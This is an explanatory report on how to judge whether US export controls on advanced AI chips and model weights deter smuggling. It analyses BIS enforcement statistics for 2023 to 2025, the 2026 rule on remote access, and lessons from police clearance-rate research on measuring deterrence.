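# How to tell whether controls on AI chips and models deter violations

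## What the controls forbid and what deterrence means

United States export controls on AI chips require a company to get a government licence before it sends the most powerful AI processors to China or to certain other buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. The processors are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do the arithmetic behind training and running AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives a military reason for the rules, saying that China wants the chips for AI models that would help it overtake the armed forces of the United States and its allies.

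Governments cite fines, indictments, seizures and inspections as evidence that controls on AI chips and models are working. Those figures describe what officials caught, but they don't show whether smuggling has fallen. Judging that requires knowing what the rules forbid, which has changed almost every year, and what would count as deterrence.

### Which chips, and who needs a licence

The controls on advanced AI chips date from 7 October 2022 and covered Nvidia's leading data-centre chips, the A100 and H100. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia then cut the speed of the data link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and offered the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. This was legal because the 2022 rule used link speed as one of its tests.

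The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped that test in October 2023. Under the replacement, described in its *Public Information on Export Controls Imposed on Advanced Computing*, a chip needs a licence if it exceeds either a performance threshold or a new threshold for performance density, meaning computing power relative to the chip's size. The performance measure is "total processing performance" (TPP), which combines how many operations a chip does per second with the length of the numbers it works on. Within a week the government had told Nvidia that the rule applied immediately to its data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*, 2023).

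Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. BIS began requiring a licence for the H20 in the spring of 2025, and that summer it approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

It is therefore slightly inaccurate to say that the United States has "barred" these chips. Exporters need a licence, and until 2026 BIS reviewed applications for China under a "presumption of denial", which meant that exporters could expect a refusal. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes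 per second to case-by-case review. Among other conditions, a seller's shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what it ships to American customers, and an independent US laboratory has to test the goods.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The legal channel therefore opened and, for now, closed again within a single year. This matters to anyone counting smugglers, because a buyer who can get an H200 lawfully has much less need of a smuggler.

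The controls depend on where the buyer is based as well as where the chips are going. Since November 2023 an exporter has needed a licence to supply any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5), such as China. The licence requirement therefore covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore as well as its head office. The 2023 rule also required licences for more than 40 other countries where BIS saw a heightened risk of diversion, in which someone buys a chip legally and sends it on to a buyer who is not allowed to have it. BIS presumed approval for most buyers in those countries.

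For about a year, it was unclear whether the licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries still applied. The doubt arose because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the outgoing Biden administration had issued in January 2025. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still applied, in guidance summarised in the legal alert *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

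### The rule of 16 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later. It adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, five countries where the agency sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

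The other large change concerns renting. A Chinese company can use chips without owning them by paying a data centre in another country and sending it work over the internet. BIS held in a 2009 opinion, and again in 2014, that providing computing power this way was not an export, so the controls did not cover it. The law firm Wiley describes that history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies from embargoed countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or roughly 570 chips at the January ceiling of 21,000. Data centres already above the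 threshold have 90 days to get a licence, and the requirement does not apply to the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

Controls on AI models have been less consistent. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models, but the November rule formally removed that provision. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that the Trump administration restricted foreign access to the most advanced models of the American developer Anthropic during 2026.

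The November rule changed what counts as a violation. According to Wiley, a data centre in Malaysia that rented a thousand advanced chips to a Chinese company broke no export rule before 19 November. If it continues without a licence after the 90 days run out, it faces "future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers the rule's claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements contestable. If the number of remote-access cases jumps in 2027, part of the increase will be due to the new rule.

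### What it means to deter

Deterrence is the reduction in violations that happens because people expect to be caught and punished. Measuring it requires an estimate of how many violations people would have committed without that expectation, because nobody observes this counterfactual.

Suppose a broker in Singapore gets an order for 200 H100s from a buyer in Shenzhen. If she turns it down because a competitor has just gone to prison, the control has deterred her. If she accepts and customs officers seize the crates at the airport, the control has stopped the shipment but has not deterred her. If she quotes a price so high, or a delivery date so far off, that the buyer orders Chinese chips instead, the control has prevented the sale by making it too expensive or too slow.

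Deterrence can be hard to distinguish from the controls' other effects. Part of a broker's high price, for example, may be what she charges for the risk of prison, and that part reflects fear of punishment. But the distinction matters because a seizure stops only the shipment that someone inspects, so a government that relies on seizures has to keep making them. Deterrence also stops shipments that no inspector would have seen.

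Smuggling can also fall for reasons unrelated to enforcement. Legal sales can reduce it, and so can Chinese policy. In 2025 Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had made for China, according to the Congressional Research Service. According to the same report, Chinese firms may also stockpile chips when they see a rule coming, and BIS cited stockpiling as a reason for not giving industry six months' notice in 2022. A company that has stockpiled chips will buy few for a while, whatever it thinks its chances of getting caught are.

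In a loose sense, controls also deter lawful applicants. When BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review, it estimated that the change would bring 100 more licence applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they do not expect a refusal. The number of refusals in earlier years was therefore a poor measure of how many sales the policy had prevented.

### Why a count of cases cannot settle the matter

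The number of cases that a government reports breaks down like this:

recorded cases = violations attempted × share detected × share charged

This is true by definition, as long as each attempt leads to at most one case. It is useful because officials publish the left-hand side, but whether smuggling has fallen depends on the first term on the right.

A hypothetical country records 50 cases in one year and 100 in the next. In this simplified example, prosecutors charge everyone investigators detect, and investigators detected 5% of 1,000 attempts in the first year. The table shows three ways the second year's count could reach 100.

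| | Attempts | Share detected | Recorded cases | Attempts nobody detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 950 |
| Second year, if detection doubled | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 900 |
| Second year, if smuggling doubled | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 1,900 |
| Second year, if smuggling halved and detection quadrupled | 500 | 20% | 100 | 400 |

The press release would be the same in all three scenarios, but the number of undetected attempts falls slightly in one, doubles in another and drops by more than half in the third. Other scenarios are possible too. If there were 2,000 attempts each year, investigators detected 5% of them, and prosecutors went from charging half of the people they could have charged in the first year to charging all of them in the second, the count would rise from 50 to 100 with no change in what smugglers or investigators did.

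Certainty is the chance of being caught and punished, which in the identity is roughly the share detected multiplied by the share charged. Severity is the size of the punishment. It does not appear in the identity, though it may well affect how many people try. Displacement means that violations move to another place, route, product or method instead of stopping, so attempts can fall on the route officials watch and rise on another.

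An estimate of attempts that does not come from enforcement would tell the rows of the table apart. It could be based on trade records, prices or surveys of what is running in Chinese data centres. A trustworthy figure for the share detected would also do so, but it is hard to get from ordinary investigations because investigators go where they already suspect something. Checks on a random sample of exported chips would give a much more reliable figure. For the share charged, it would help to know how many cases investigators passed to prosecutors and whether charging policy had changed.

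A count from outside government has the same problem. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data, it found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says these findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, which seems right. But without knowing what fraction of such purchases appears in public records, one can't estimate the total from these 56 chips, and a higher count next year might only reflect better searching.

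Counting cases has other problems. One case may involve a handful of chips and another several thousand. Cases also lag behind violations. The American software company Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021, so a count of cases for 2025 partly reflects violations from up to a decade earlier.

Even a perfect count of attempts would not measure deterrence, because it would not show how many attempts there would have been without the threat of punishment. In the row where smuggling doubled to 2,000 attempts, demand for AI chips might have grown so fast that there would have been 3,000 without that threat, in which case deterrence prevented 1,000. In the row where smuggling halved to 500, legal H200 sales might have brought it down to 500 anyway, in which case deterrence did nothing. Whether attempts rise or fall, measuring deterrence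 requires a comparison with a place, period or product that the enforcement did not affect.

Eight cases show how far the available measures get:

- The US enforcement record for 2025 is the left-hand side of the identity, the count itself, and so the natural place to start.
- Police clearance rates, the share of reported crimes that police record as solved, are the closest thing in ordinary policing to a measure of certainty.
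- Patrol experiments put extra police in some places and not in others. The untreated places stand in for the counterfactual, and researchers can look for displacement nearby.
- Estimates of how many chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025 go after the number of violations directly, without relying on what officials caught.
- Grey-market prices during the H20 ban of 2025 bear on cost, and the ban had a beginning and an end, which makes a before-and-after comparison possible.
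- Malaysia's permit rule, together with the gap in trade statistics, tests whether customs data can reveal a change in diversion after one country tightens its rules.
- Inspections, including those in the case of the American server maker Supermicro, show what officials can learn by visiting the hardware, and how much depends on whether they choose the sites at random.
- Remote computing and copied models are the hard case for all of the above, because no chip has to cross a border.

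## The US enforcement record for 2025

The fullest official claim that the controls deter comes from BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. It describes enforcement as "far stronger" in 2025 than in 2024 and credits the Trump administration's focus on "restoring the power of deterrence". It rests the claim on three statistics:

| | Calendar 2024 | Calendar 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative penalties | $10 million | $108 million |
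| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $6 million | $216 million |
| Indictments | 112 | 162 |

Administrative penalties are civil fines that BIS imposes itself. The second row shows the money that courts order defendants to pay in criminal cases that BIS agents helped investigate. For the fiscal year (1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025), the report also lists 65 convictions, 53 administrative actions, 455 warning letters, 705 detentions of suspect shipments and 232 seizures.

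Counts like these can't show whether fewer people tried to smuggle chips, but they might show that brokers had more reason to believe the threat of punishment in 2025 than a year earlier. The threat deters brokers only if they have reason to believe it. For AI chips, the record mostly doesn't show such a change, because a couple of cases produced nearly all of the money and none of the listed convictions involved an AI chip.

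### Where the money came from

Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 and also agreed to a civil penalty of $95.3 million for supplying chip-design tools to a Chinese military university. That penalty makes up 88% of the $108.1 million in civil penalties that BIS lists for the fiscal year. The other nine penalties total $12.8 million, not far above the $10 million for all of 2024.

The criminal total is just as concentrated in a few cases. Cadence's criminal fine of $78.5 million makes up 93% of the criminal fines for the fiscal year. One defendant's forfeiture of $70.2 million makes up 86% of the forfeitures, in a case unrelated to chips. BIS lists that case under helicopter parts sent to the Philippines, and the charges included aircraft fraud and 68 counts of employing a mechanic who had no certificate. Cadence and the helicopter case together produced $249 million of the $279 million that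 BIS counted in fiscal 2025.

BIS's tables may count some of Cadence's penalties twice. BIS suspended half of the civil penalty until the company paid the criminal one. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, puts Cadence's combined penalties and forfeitures at $140 million. That is $34 million less than the sum of the two fines in BIS's tables, probably because the government credited part of one against the other.

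The report's summary also miscalculates the rise from $16 million to $324 million, calling it an "18-fold increase" when it is about 20-fold. Rounding can't explain the gap, since even the largest 2024 figures that would round to $10 million and $6 million give a ratio of 19. Jeffrey Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, correctly says "more than 18-fold" in *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress. The error understates the increase, so it is unlikely to be an attempt to make enforcement look stronger.

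The report's figure of $108 million for calendar 2025 is odd in a similar way. Penalties for the fiscal year also total $108 million, but $4.4 million of that dates from late 2024. The calendar figure is therefore right only if BIS imposed about another $4.4 million in the last three months of 2025, when the government was shut down for 43 days. That is possible, but it seems at least as likely that someone put the fiscal-year total under the wrong heading.

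The choice of baseline affects the result much more than either slip. According to BIS's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026*, the agency's cases in fiscal 2024 brought over $6.5 million in civil penalties, nearly $5 million in criminal fines, nearly $3 million in forfeitures and over $15 million in restitution. These add up to about $30 million, compared with the $16 million BIS reports for calendar 2024. The total rose between nine- and tenfold from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2025, about half the increase in the calendar-year figures.

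The increase disappears if the comparison starts one year earlier, in fiscal 2023. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023* records $303.4 million in civil penalties, including $300 million from the disk-drive maker Seagate for continuing to supply the Chinese company Huawei. With criminal penalties added, the fiscal 2023 total was about $318 million, compared with $279 million for fiscal 2025.

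| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | $303.4 million | over $6.5 million | $108.1 million |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $14.1 million | about $23 million | $170.8 million |
| Administrative actions | 147 | nearly 70 | 53 |
| Denial orders after a conviction | 102 | 42 | 29 |
| Detentions | 634 | over 700 | 705 |
| Seizures | 185 | over 2,600 | 232 |
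| End-use checks | 1,509 | over 1,440 | 1,840 |

A denial order bars someone from taking part in US exports, and an end-use check is a visit by officials to confirm that an exported item is, or will be, where the exporter said. Apart from the end-use checks, the counts in the table give little evidence that enforcement surged in 2025. Administrative actions fell by almost two-thirds in two years. Convictions fell from 67 in fiscal 2023 to 65, and warning letters from 515 to 455. Seizures fell from over 2,600 to 232 in a single year, a drop so large that the two source documents probably counted different things.

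BIS's record did improve on some measures. Courts imposed 2,668 months of imprisonment in fiscal 2025, compared with 1,779 in fiscal 2023, and the total was still higher without the 405 months in the helicopter case. Civil penalties other than the largest were also higher in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2023, when they came to only $3.4 million.

Indictments, which rose by 45%, are the best of the three headline statistics because one large case can't dominate them. But BIS doesn't break them down by product, and like any count of cases, they can rise for several reasons.

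### What the cases were about

The annual report lists 63 of the 65 convictions, and courts sealed the other two. None of the 63 concerns AI chips. Firearms, firearm parts or ammunition account for 28, mostly going to Mexico, the Caribbean and Canada. The rest include several shipments of aircraft parts and electronics to Russia, a heroin and fentanyl conspiracy involving drones sent to Mexico, false export papers for stolen vehicles, and the sale of unregistered pesticides.

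Two convictions, Cadence's and Lin Chen's, come close to the subject of AI chips and models. Chen sent semiconductor manufacturing equipment to a Chinese company on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. Chen was sentenced to four months in prison and fined $5,000.

The record includes firearms cases because BIS controls exports of many firearms. It took over those controls from the State Department in March 2020, according to *Export Controls* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The firearms prosecutions may well deter gun smugglers, but it is much less clear that a prison sentence for sending rifles to Mexico would worry someone who buys servers in Malaysia.

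The 53 administrative actions are no closer to AI chips:

- BIS issued 29 of them as denial orders against people whom courts had already convicted, mostly of smuggling guns and ammunition.
- Another 13 were temporary denial orders, mostly against Russian airlines that flew American-made or American-equipped aircraft without permission.
- The remaining 11 were settlements, ten of which carried a fine. Three involved Chinese chip or technology companies, but none involved the sale of an AI processor. BIS reached six of the 11 before President Trump took office on 20 January 2025.

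Nobody on BIS's list for 2025 went to prison for shipping an H100, but investigators did pursue AI chip cases. The chip controls date from October 2022, so a conviction by September 2025 would have required a violation, an investigation and a sentence within three years. Most of the chip cases were at an earlier stage. In February 2026 David Peters (2026), the assistant secretary in charge of export enforcement, told a House subcommittee about recent indictments and arrests in Texas and Florida for smuggling AI chips. A month later prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send China $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro's servers. These indictments could deter other smugglers, but they came too late to explain any deterrence in 2025.

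Penalties on large companies also come years after the violations, as Cadence's did. In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million penalty on Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, for exports from 2020 to 2022. If the threat of punishment began to deter violations in 2025, penalty totals might not fall until around 2030.

### What BIS set out to count

In *Protect U.S. Critical and Emerging Technology*, a statement of goals under the names of three senior Biden administration officials, BIS promised that by 30 September 2025 it would raise "enforcement outcomes" by 15% and end-use checks by 25%.

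The statement doesn't give the starting figures. The 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025 were 28% more than in fiscal 2024 and 22% more than in fiscal 2023, so BIS either met its target for checks or narrowly missed it. The target for enforcement outcomes is harder to judge because the statement doesn't define an outcome. Indictments rose by far more than 15%, administrative actions fell, and detentions barely changed.

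A target for more outcomes is a flawed measure of deterrence, because BIS would miss it if fear of being caught stopped smugglers, and the agency can meet it with easy cases. The target for checks is better, since BIS controls how many it makes and more checks should raise the chance of catching someone. However, how much officials can prove with a check depends on how they choose the sites.

An older Commerce Department measure combined investigative actions that prevented a violation with cases that led to prosecution. The department later reworded it to cover actions resulting in "a deterrence or prevention of a violation" and cases that led to a charge, still as one number. GAO shows that this number grew 32%, from 1,403 in 2013 to 1,846 in 2023.

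GAO describes the preventive actions as detaining suspect exports, seizing unauthorised shipments and sending warning letters. BIS recorded 1,334 of these in fiscal 2023, compared with 67 convictions, so they probably make up most of the total. A seizure stops a shipment that the threat of punishment failed to deter. BIS doesn't know about a broker who turns down an illegal order, so she is never counted. The measure therefore rises when agents find more people who weren't deterred.

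### The argument for larger penalties

The officials' argument is worth considering because it is about incentives and doesn't depend on the totals. Kessler says that penalties used to be "anemic" and that too many companies saw export controls "as a cost of doing business". Peters partly blames the law. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the maximum financial penalty is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. The equivalent law for weapons allows up to about $1.2 million per transaction, even if the transaction was small.

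If BIS detected 5% of violations and always imposed a fine of twice the transaction's value, the expected fine would be 10% of that value, and a seller with a profit margin above 10% would still come out ahead on average. The risk of prison changes that calculation for individuals, but a company can't be imprisoned. If actual fines were well below the maximum, as they seem to have been in 2024, violations would have cost even less.

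Doubling the 5% detection rate would raise the expected fine as much as doubling the fine itself, but whether both would change behaviour equally is a question for research on crime. The $252 million that Applied Materials paid was the legal maximum of twice the value of the exports, so the exports were worth about $126 million. Because the cap rises with the value of the goods, a jump in total penalties may only mean that BIS caught a bigger violator.

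The companies that pay large fines are also different from the people who smuggle chips. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS found that Applied Materials' compliance staff had used the wrong legal test to decide whether machines assembled in South Korea still needed a licence. Bosch, the German engineering company, agreed to a penalty of about $36 million in June 2026, partly because its small export-control team had not coped with a complicated rule from 2020. Companies like these have reputations and assets to protect, and a $95 million penalty on Cadence plausibly made their boards take notice. But a broker who works through a shell company can close it and open another. Large corporate fines might therefore improve compliance at chip and server makers, which would make smuggling harder, without deterring the smugglers themselves.

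Evidence that companies have changed their behaviour would support Kessler and Peters much better than the penalty totals do, and the most direct evidence would be compliance spending. If companies used to treat fines as a business cost and no longer do, they should have hired more export-control staff since 2025, and exporters of AI chips should have hired more than companies whose products need no licence. BIS surveyed about 200 semiconductor suppliers in fiscal 2023 for a study of the industry, and it could use a similar survey to ask each supplier what it spent on compliance before and after the Cadence settlement.

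Voluntary disclosures, in which a company reports its own violation, are harder to interpret. Bosch reported itself, and the Justice Department cited that when it declined to bring criminal charges. More disclosures might mean companies fear getting caught, but they might also mean more violations or better internal audits. BIS policy also affects the number, because BIS announced in fiscal 2023 that it would treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant possible violation as an aggravating factor. The time between a violation and its disclosure might be more informative than the number of disclosures, because a company that is more worried should report sooner.

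Refused orders are the closest measure of deterrence. BIS already collects some of this information through Project Guardian, in which agents ask manufacturers of sought-after items to report suspicious requests. The project produced 37 leads in fiscal 2023. If server makers and distributors logged every sale they turned down over export concerns, BIS could see whether refusals became more common after a large penalty. It should also count suspicious requests, since refusals could rise just because requests did.

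One figure in the annual report might reflect a change in behaviour, though BIS doesn't present it that way. The office that advises exporters answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, about 15% more than the year before. Perhaps more companies were afraid of making a mistake, but the rules changed several times that year, and confusion about them would also increase inquiries.

Meanwhile, the government may be making compliance harder. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry as it emphasises enforcement. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* adds that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen. Larger fines may not deter companies from breaking rules they don't understand.

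Kessler's testimony includes an example of the right kind of evidence, but it concerns cars. He says that after talks with BIS about a rule on Chinese and other foreign technology in connected vehicles, several carmakers decided to remove that technology from the models they sell in the United States. A similar account of chip distributors dropping customers would be more useful than another enforcement total.

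Peters told the subcommittee that violators of controls on chips and other sensitive exports exploit the agency's small staff "by increasing their diversion activities" and by using more complex networks. He was asking for money, so he had a reason to stress the threat. If he is right, diversion was growing while penalties rose steeply. The penalties may still have deterred some violations, since diversion might have grown faster without them, but the growth is hard to reconcile with the claim that BIS has restored deterrence.

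### Budget, staff and the claim that enforcement pays for itself

Officials also argue that enforcement earns more than it costs. According to Peters, BIS's enforcement arm received $87 million in fiscal 2025 and generated $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution. That is about $3.20 for every dollar it received. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the same argument for hiring more agents.

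The return depends almost entirely on two cases. Without Cadence and the helicopter case, the fiscal 2025 total falls to about $30 million, roughly a third of the budget. Fiscal 2024, which had no such windfall, also brought in about $30 million, against a budget of $86 million. BIS puts the average since 2012 at over $3.3 million in penalties per agent per year, but the fiscal 2024 total was only about $200,000 for each of its roughly 150 agents. The long-run average includes a few very large settlements, such as the $1.19 billion penalty on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE.

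Revenue is a poor measure of deterrence because fines come from violations. A programme that deterred every smuggler would collect no fines, but it would still be worth the $87 million if the chips matter as much to national security as the government says.

The complaint that enforcement is understaffed is more convincing. In its fiscal 2026 budget request, BIS said its field agents handled an average of 23 cases each, while agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations handled six to ten. Only 12 BIS officers worked overseas. In a speech published by BIS, a Biden administration enforcement official compared the bureau's roughly 150 agents and 40 analysts with the more than 32 million exports in 2021 of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. That is more than 200,000 exports per agent. Nearly all of those exports were presumably legal, but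 a staff that size can examine only a tiny fraction closely.

Staff numbers have grown, but more slowly than some of the work. GAO found that enforcement positions rose by 44% between 2013 and 2024, from 171 to 247. BIS processed 53% more licence applications in 2023 than in 2013, and added 151% more parties to the Entity List.

Congress raised BIS's total budget from $191 million to $235 million in fiscal 2026, and the administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. Kessler says the request would expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 and the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65.

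An increase on that scale would probably raise the real chance of getting caught, and it might well deter people. It would also make the enforcement record harder to interpret. When agents have more cases than they can handle, the number of indictments depends heavily on the number of agents, so doubling the staff should increase indictments even if smuggling stays the same.

To separate the two effects, an analyst would need to know how many more cases the extra staff should find. In 2025, GAO recommended that BIS draw up a long-term workforce plan, which BIS had last attempted in 2016, and the Commerce Department agreed. GAO had also asked for the analysis behind BIS's March 2024 staffing proposal. BIS said it had used a model of workloads and future demand, but it did not include the model in the material it gave GAO.

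## Police clearance rates and the evidence on certainty of punishment

BIS's totals don't measure a smuggler's chance of being caught. The clearance rate, which is the share of reported crimes that police record as solved, comes closer. Researchers have often used it, or the similar ratio of arrests to reported crimes, as a stand-in for certainty of punishment. But it is a worse measure than it looks, for reasons that would apply to any similar figure for export controls.

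### How police clear a crime

American police departments report crimes and clearances to the FBI, and the clearance rate is the number of clearances divided by the number of reported crimes. Police can clear a crime by arrest or by "exceptional means", and neither requires a conviction. To clear a crime by arrest, they must arrest at least one person, charge them and turn them over to a court, according to the FBI wording in Drug Policy Facts' *Clearance Rates for Reported Violent and Property Crimes in the US*. To clear it by exceptional means, they must know who and where the offender is, have enough evidence to charge them, and be unable to make the arrest for a reason outside police control. The FBI's *Offenses Cleared* gives examples such as the offender's death or a victim's refusal to cooperate with the prosecution.

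Police cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes in 2025, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). These rates overstate the chance of arrest, mainly because victims don't report most crimes. In 2022, victims reported 41.5% of violent crimes and 31.8% of property crimes, according to Justice Department survey figures in Gardner Magazine's *U.S. Crime Trends*. Police that year cleared 36.7% of the violent crimes they knew about and 12.1% of the property crimes. Multiplying the reporting and clearance rates suggests that police cleared about 15% of all violent crimes and under 4% of all property crimes. These estimates are rough because the survey and the FBI don't cover exactly the same offences, but the published clearance rate for property crime is about three times the estimated rate for all property crime.

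Police also clear some cases without arresting anyone. They cleared 508,840 violent crimes in 2025 but made an estimated 413,991 arrests for violent crime. The difference of about 95,000 doesn't measure how many crimes were cleared without an arrest, because one arrest can clear several crimes and several arrests may clear only one. In the 2004 edition of its rules, the FBI said that its published data did not separate clearances by arrest from clearances without one.

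The third problem is timing, because a clearance counts in the year police make it, even if the crime happened years earlier. Suppose police in one city solve half of each year's murders within the year and another tenth in the following year. With a steady 100 murders a year, the city reports a clearance rate of 60%. If murders then fall to 82, about the size of the national drop in 2025, police clear 41 of that year's murders and ten from the year before, and the rate rises to 62% even though the police are no better at solving murders. In *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century*, crime analyst Jeff Asher puts the national murder clearance rate for 2025 at 66.5%, up from about 50% in 2021 and 2022. Old cases probably explain a few points of that rise, but not most of it.

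Falling crime can raise the ratio in another way. Among police departments that reported arrests for both years, arrests for violent crime fell by 2% between 2024 and 2025, while violent crime nationally fell by about 9%. Arrests per reported crime therefore rose by roughly 8%, even though arrests fell. The risk to each offender may really have increased, since the same detectives had fewer cases. But in that case the fall in crime raised certainty, and concluding that certainty had reduced crime would reverse cause and effect.

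### Campbell's law

In the 1970s the American social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Clearance rates were one of his examples of what is now called Campbell's law. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick had found that a burglar whom police caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, because each confession cleared a case. Skolnick believed many of these burglars confessed to crimes they hadn't committed.

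The best-documented case of reclassification concerns the crime rate, which supplies the denominator of the clearance rate. During President Nixon's crackdown on crime, police left some complaints out of the records and moved other crimes into less serious categories. *Getting the Crime Rate Down* examined the crime data for Washington, D.C., in detail and compared them with other cities' data. Reclassifying unsolved crimes also raises the clearance rate. If police have recorded 1,000 burglaries and cleared 130, the rate is 13%. If they reclassify 200 of the unsolved burglaries as less serious offenses, the rate rises to just over 16%, and recorded burglaries fall by a fifth.

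Police can also make the clearance rate misleading without altering records. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) presents an economic model in which the rate improves while both crime and wrongful arrests rise. If police face only weak penalties for arresting the wrong person, they investigate less carefully. Arrests still clear cases, but the people arrested are no longer mainly guilty, so potential offenders have less reason to expect that committing a crime will raise their risk of arrest.

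BIS's target for "enforcement outcomes" invited similar distortions, because agents might have met it by closing doubtful inquiries with warning letters.

### An error that looks like deterrence

Researchers used to test whether arrests reduce crime by comparing places or years. They usually found less reported crime where police made more arrests per reported crime. But reported crime is both the outcome and the denominator of the arrest rate, so any mistake in recording crime pushes reported crime and the arrest rate in opposite directions.

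In this made-up example, arrests have no effect on crime and the two cities are identical, except that police in City A record a smaller share of crimes:

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes that happened | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share recorded | 50% | 80% |
| Recorded crimes | 500 | 800 |
| Arrests | 200 | 200 |
| Arrests per recorded crime | 40% | 25% |
| Arrests per crime that happened | 20% | 20% |

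Bad record-keeping alone produces what looks like a very strong deterrent effect in the two cities' figures. City A's recorded arrest rate is 1.6 times City B's, and City B's recorded crime is 1.6 times City A's. Anyone who saw only these figures would conclude that City A has less crime because it arrests more offenders.

In real data the true arrest rate varies too, which dilutes the error without removing it. If arrests have no effect, and if recording, crime and true arrest rates are unrelated to one another, then a regression in logarithms of recorded crime on the recorded arrest rate gives a slope of

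−(variance of recording) ÷ (variance of recording + variance of true arrest rates)

If the variance of recording is a quarter of the variance of true arrest rates, the slope is −0.2, so a city with a 10% higher arrest rate would appear to have about 2% less crime. The error is hard to notice because a deterrent effect of that size is believable. Even *The Effects of the Police on Crime*, which defends a study linking aggressive policing to fewer robberies, accepts that critics were right to point out the risk.

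The economist Steven Levitt tested whether the error explained the pattern and concluded, in *Why Do Increased Arrest Rates Appear to Reduce Crime* (1998), that it did not. The method, which Levitt's 1995 working paper adapts from the economists Zvi Griliches and Jerry Hausman, uses data that follow the same places over time. Roughly, temporary recording mistakes distort year-to-year changes more than changes over several years, so comparing the two shows how much the mistakes matter.

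Arrests might reduce crime by deterring offenders, or only because offenders in jail can't commit any, which criminologists call incapacitation. Levitt separated the two effects by looking at how arrests for one crime affect other crimes. If police arrest more burglars and the effect is incapacitation, car theft should fall too, because some burglars also steal cars. If the effect is deterrence, car theft should rise as burglars switch to it. Levitt found that deterrence seemed to matter more, particularly for property crime. Because the evidence for deterrence is that some offenders switched to other crimes, overall crime may fall less than the crime police target.

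Levitt's result doesn't rule out bias from measurement error in other datasets. *The Impact of Measurement Error in Regression Models* (Pina-Sánchez, Buil-Gil and Brunton-Smith, 2022) found that errors in police-recorded crime can cause anything from negligible to severe bias in results.

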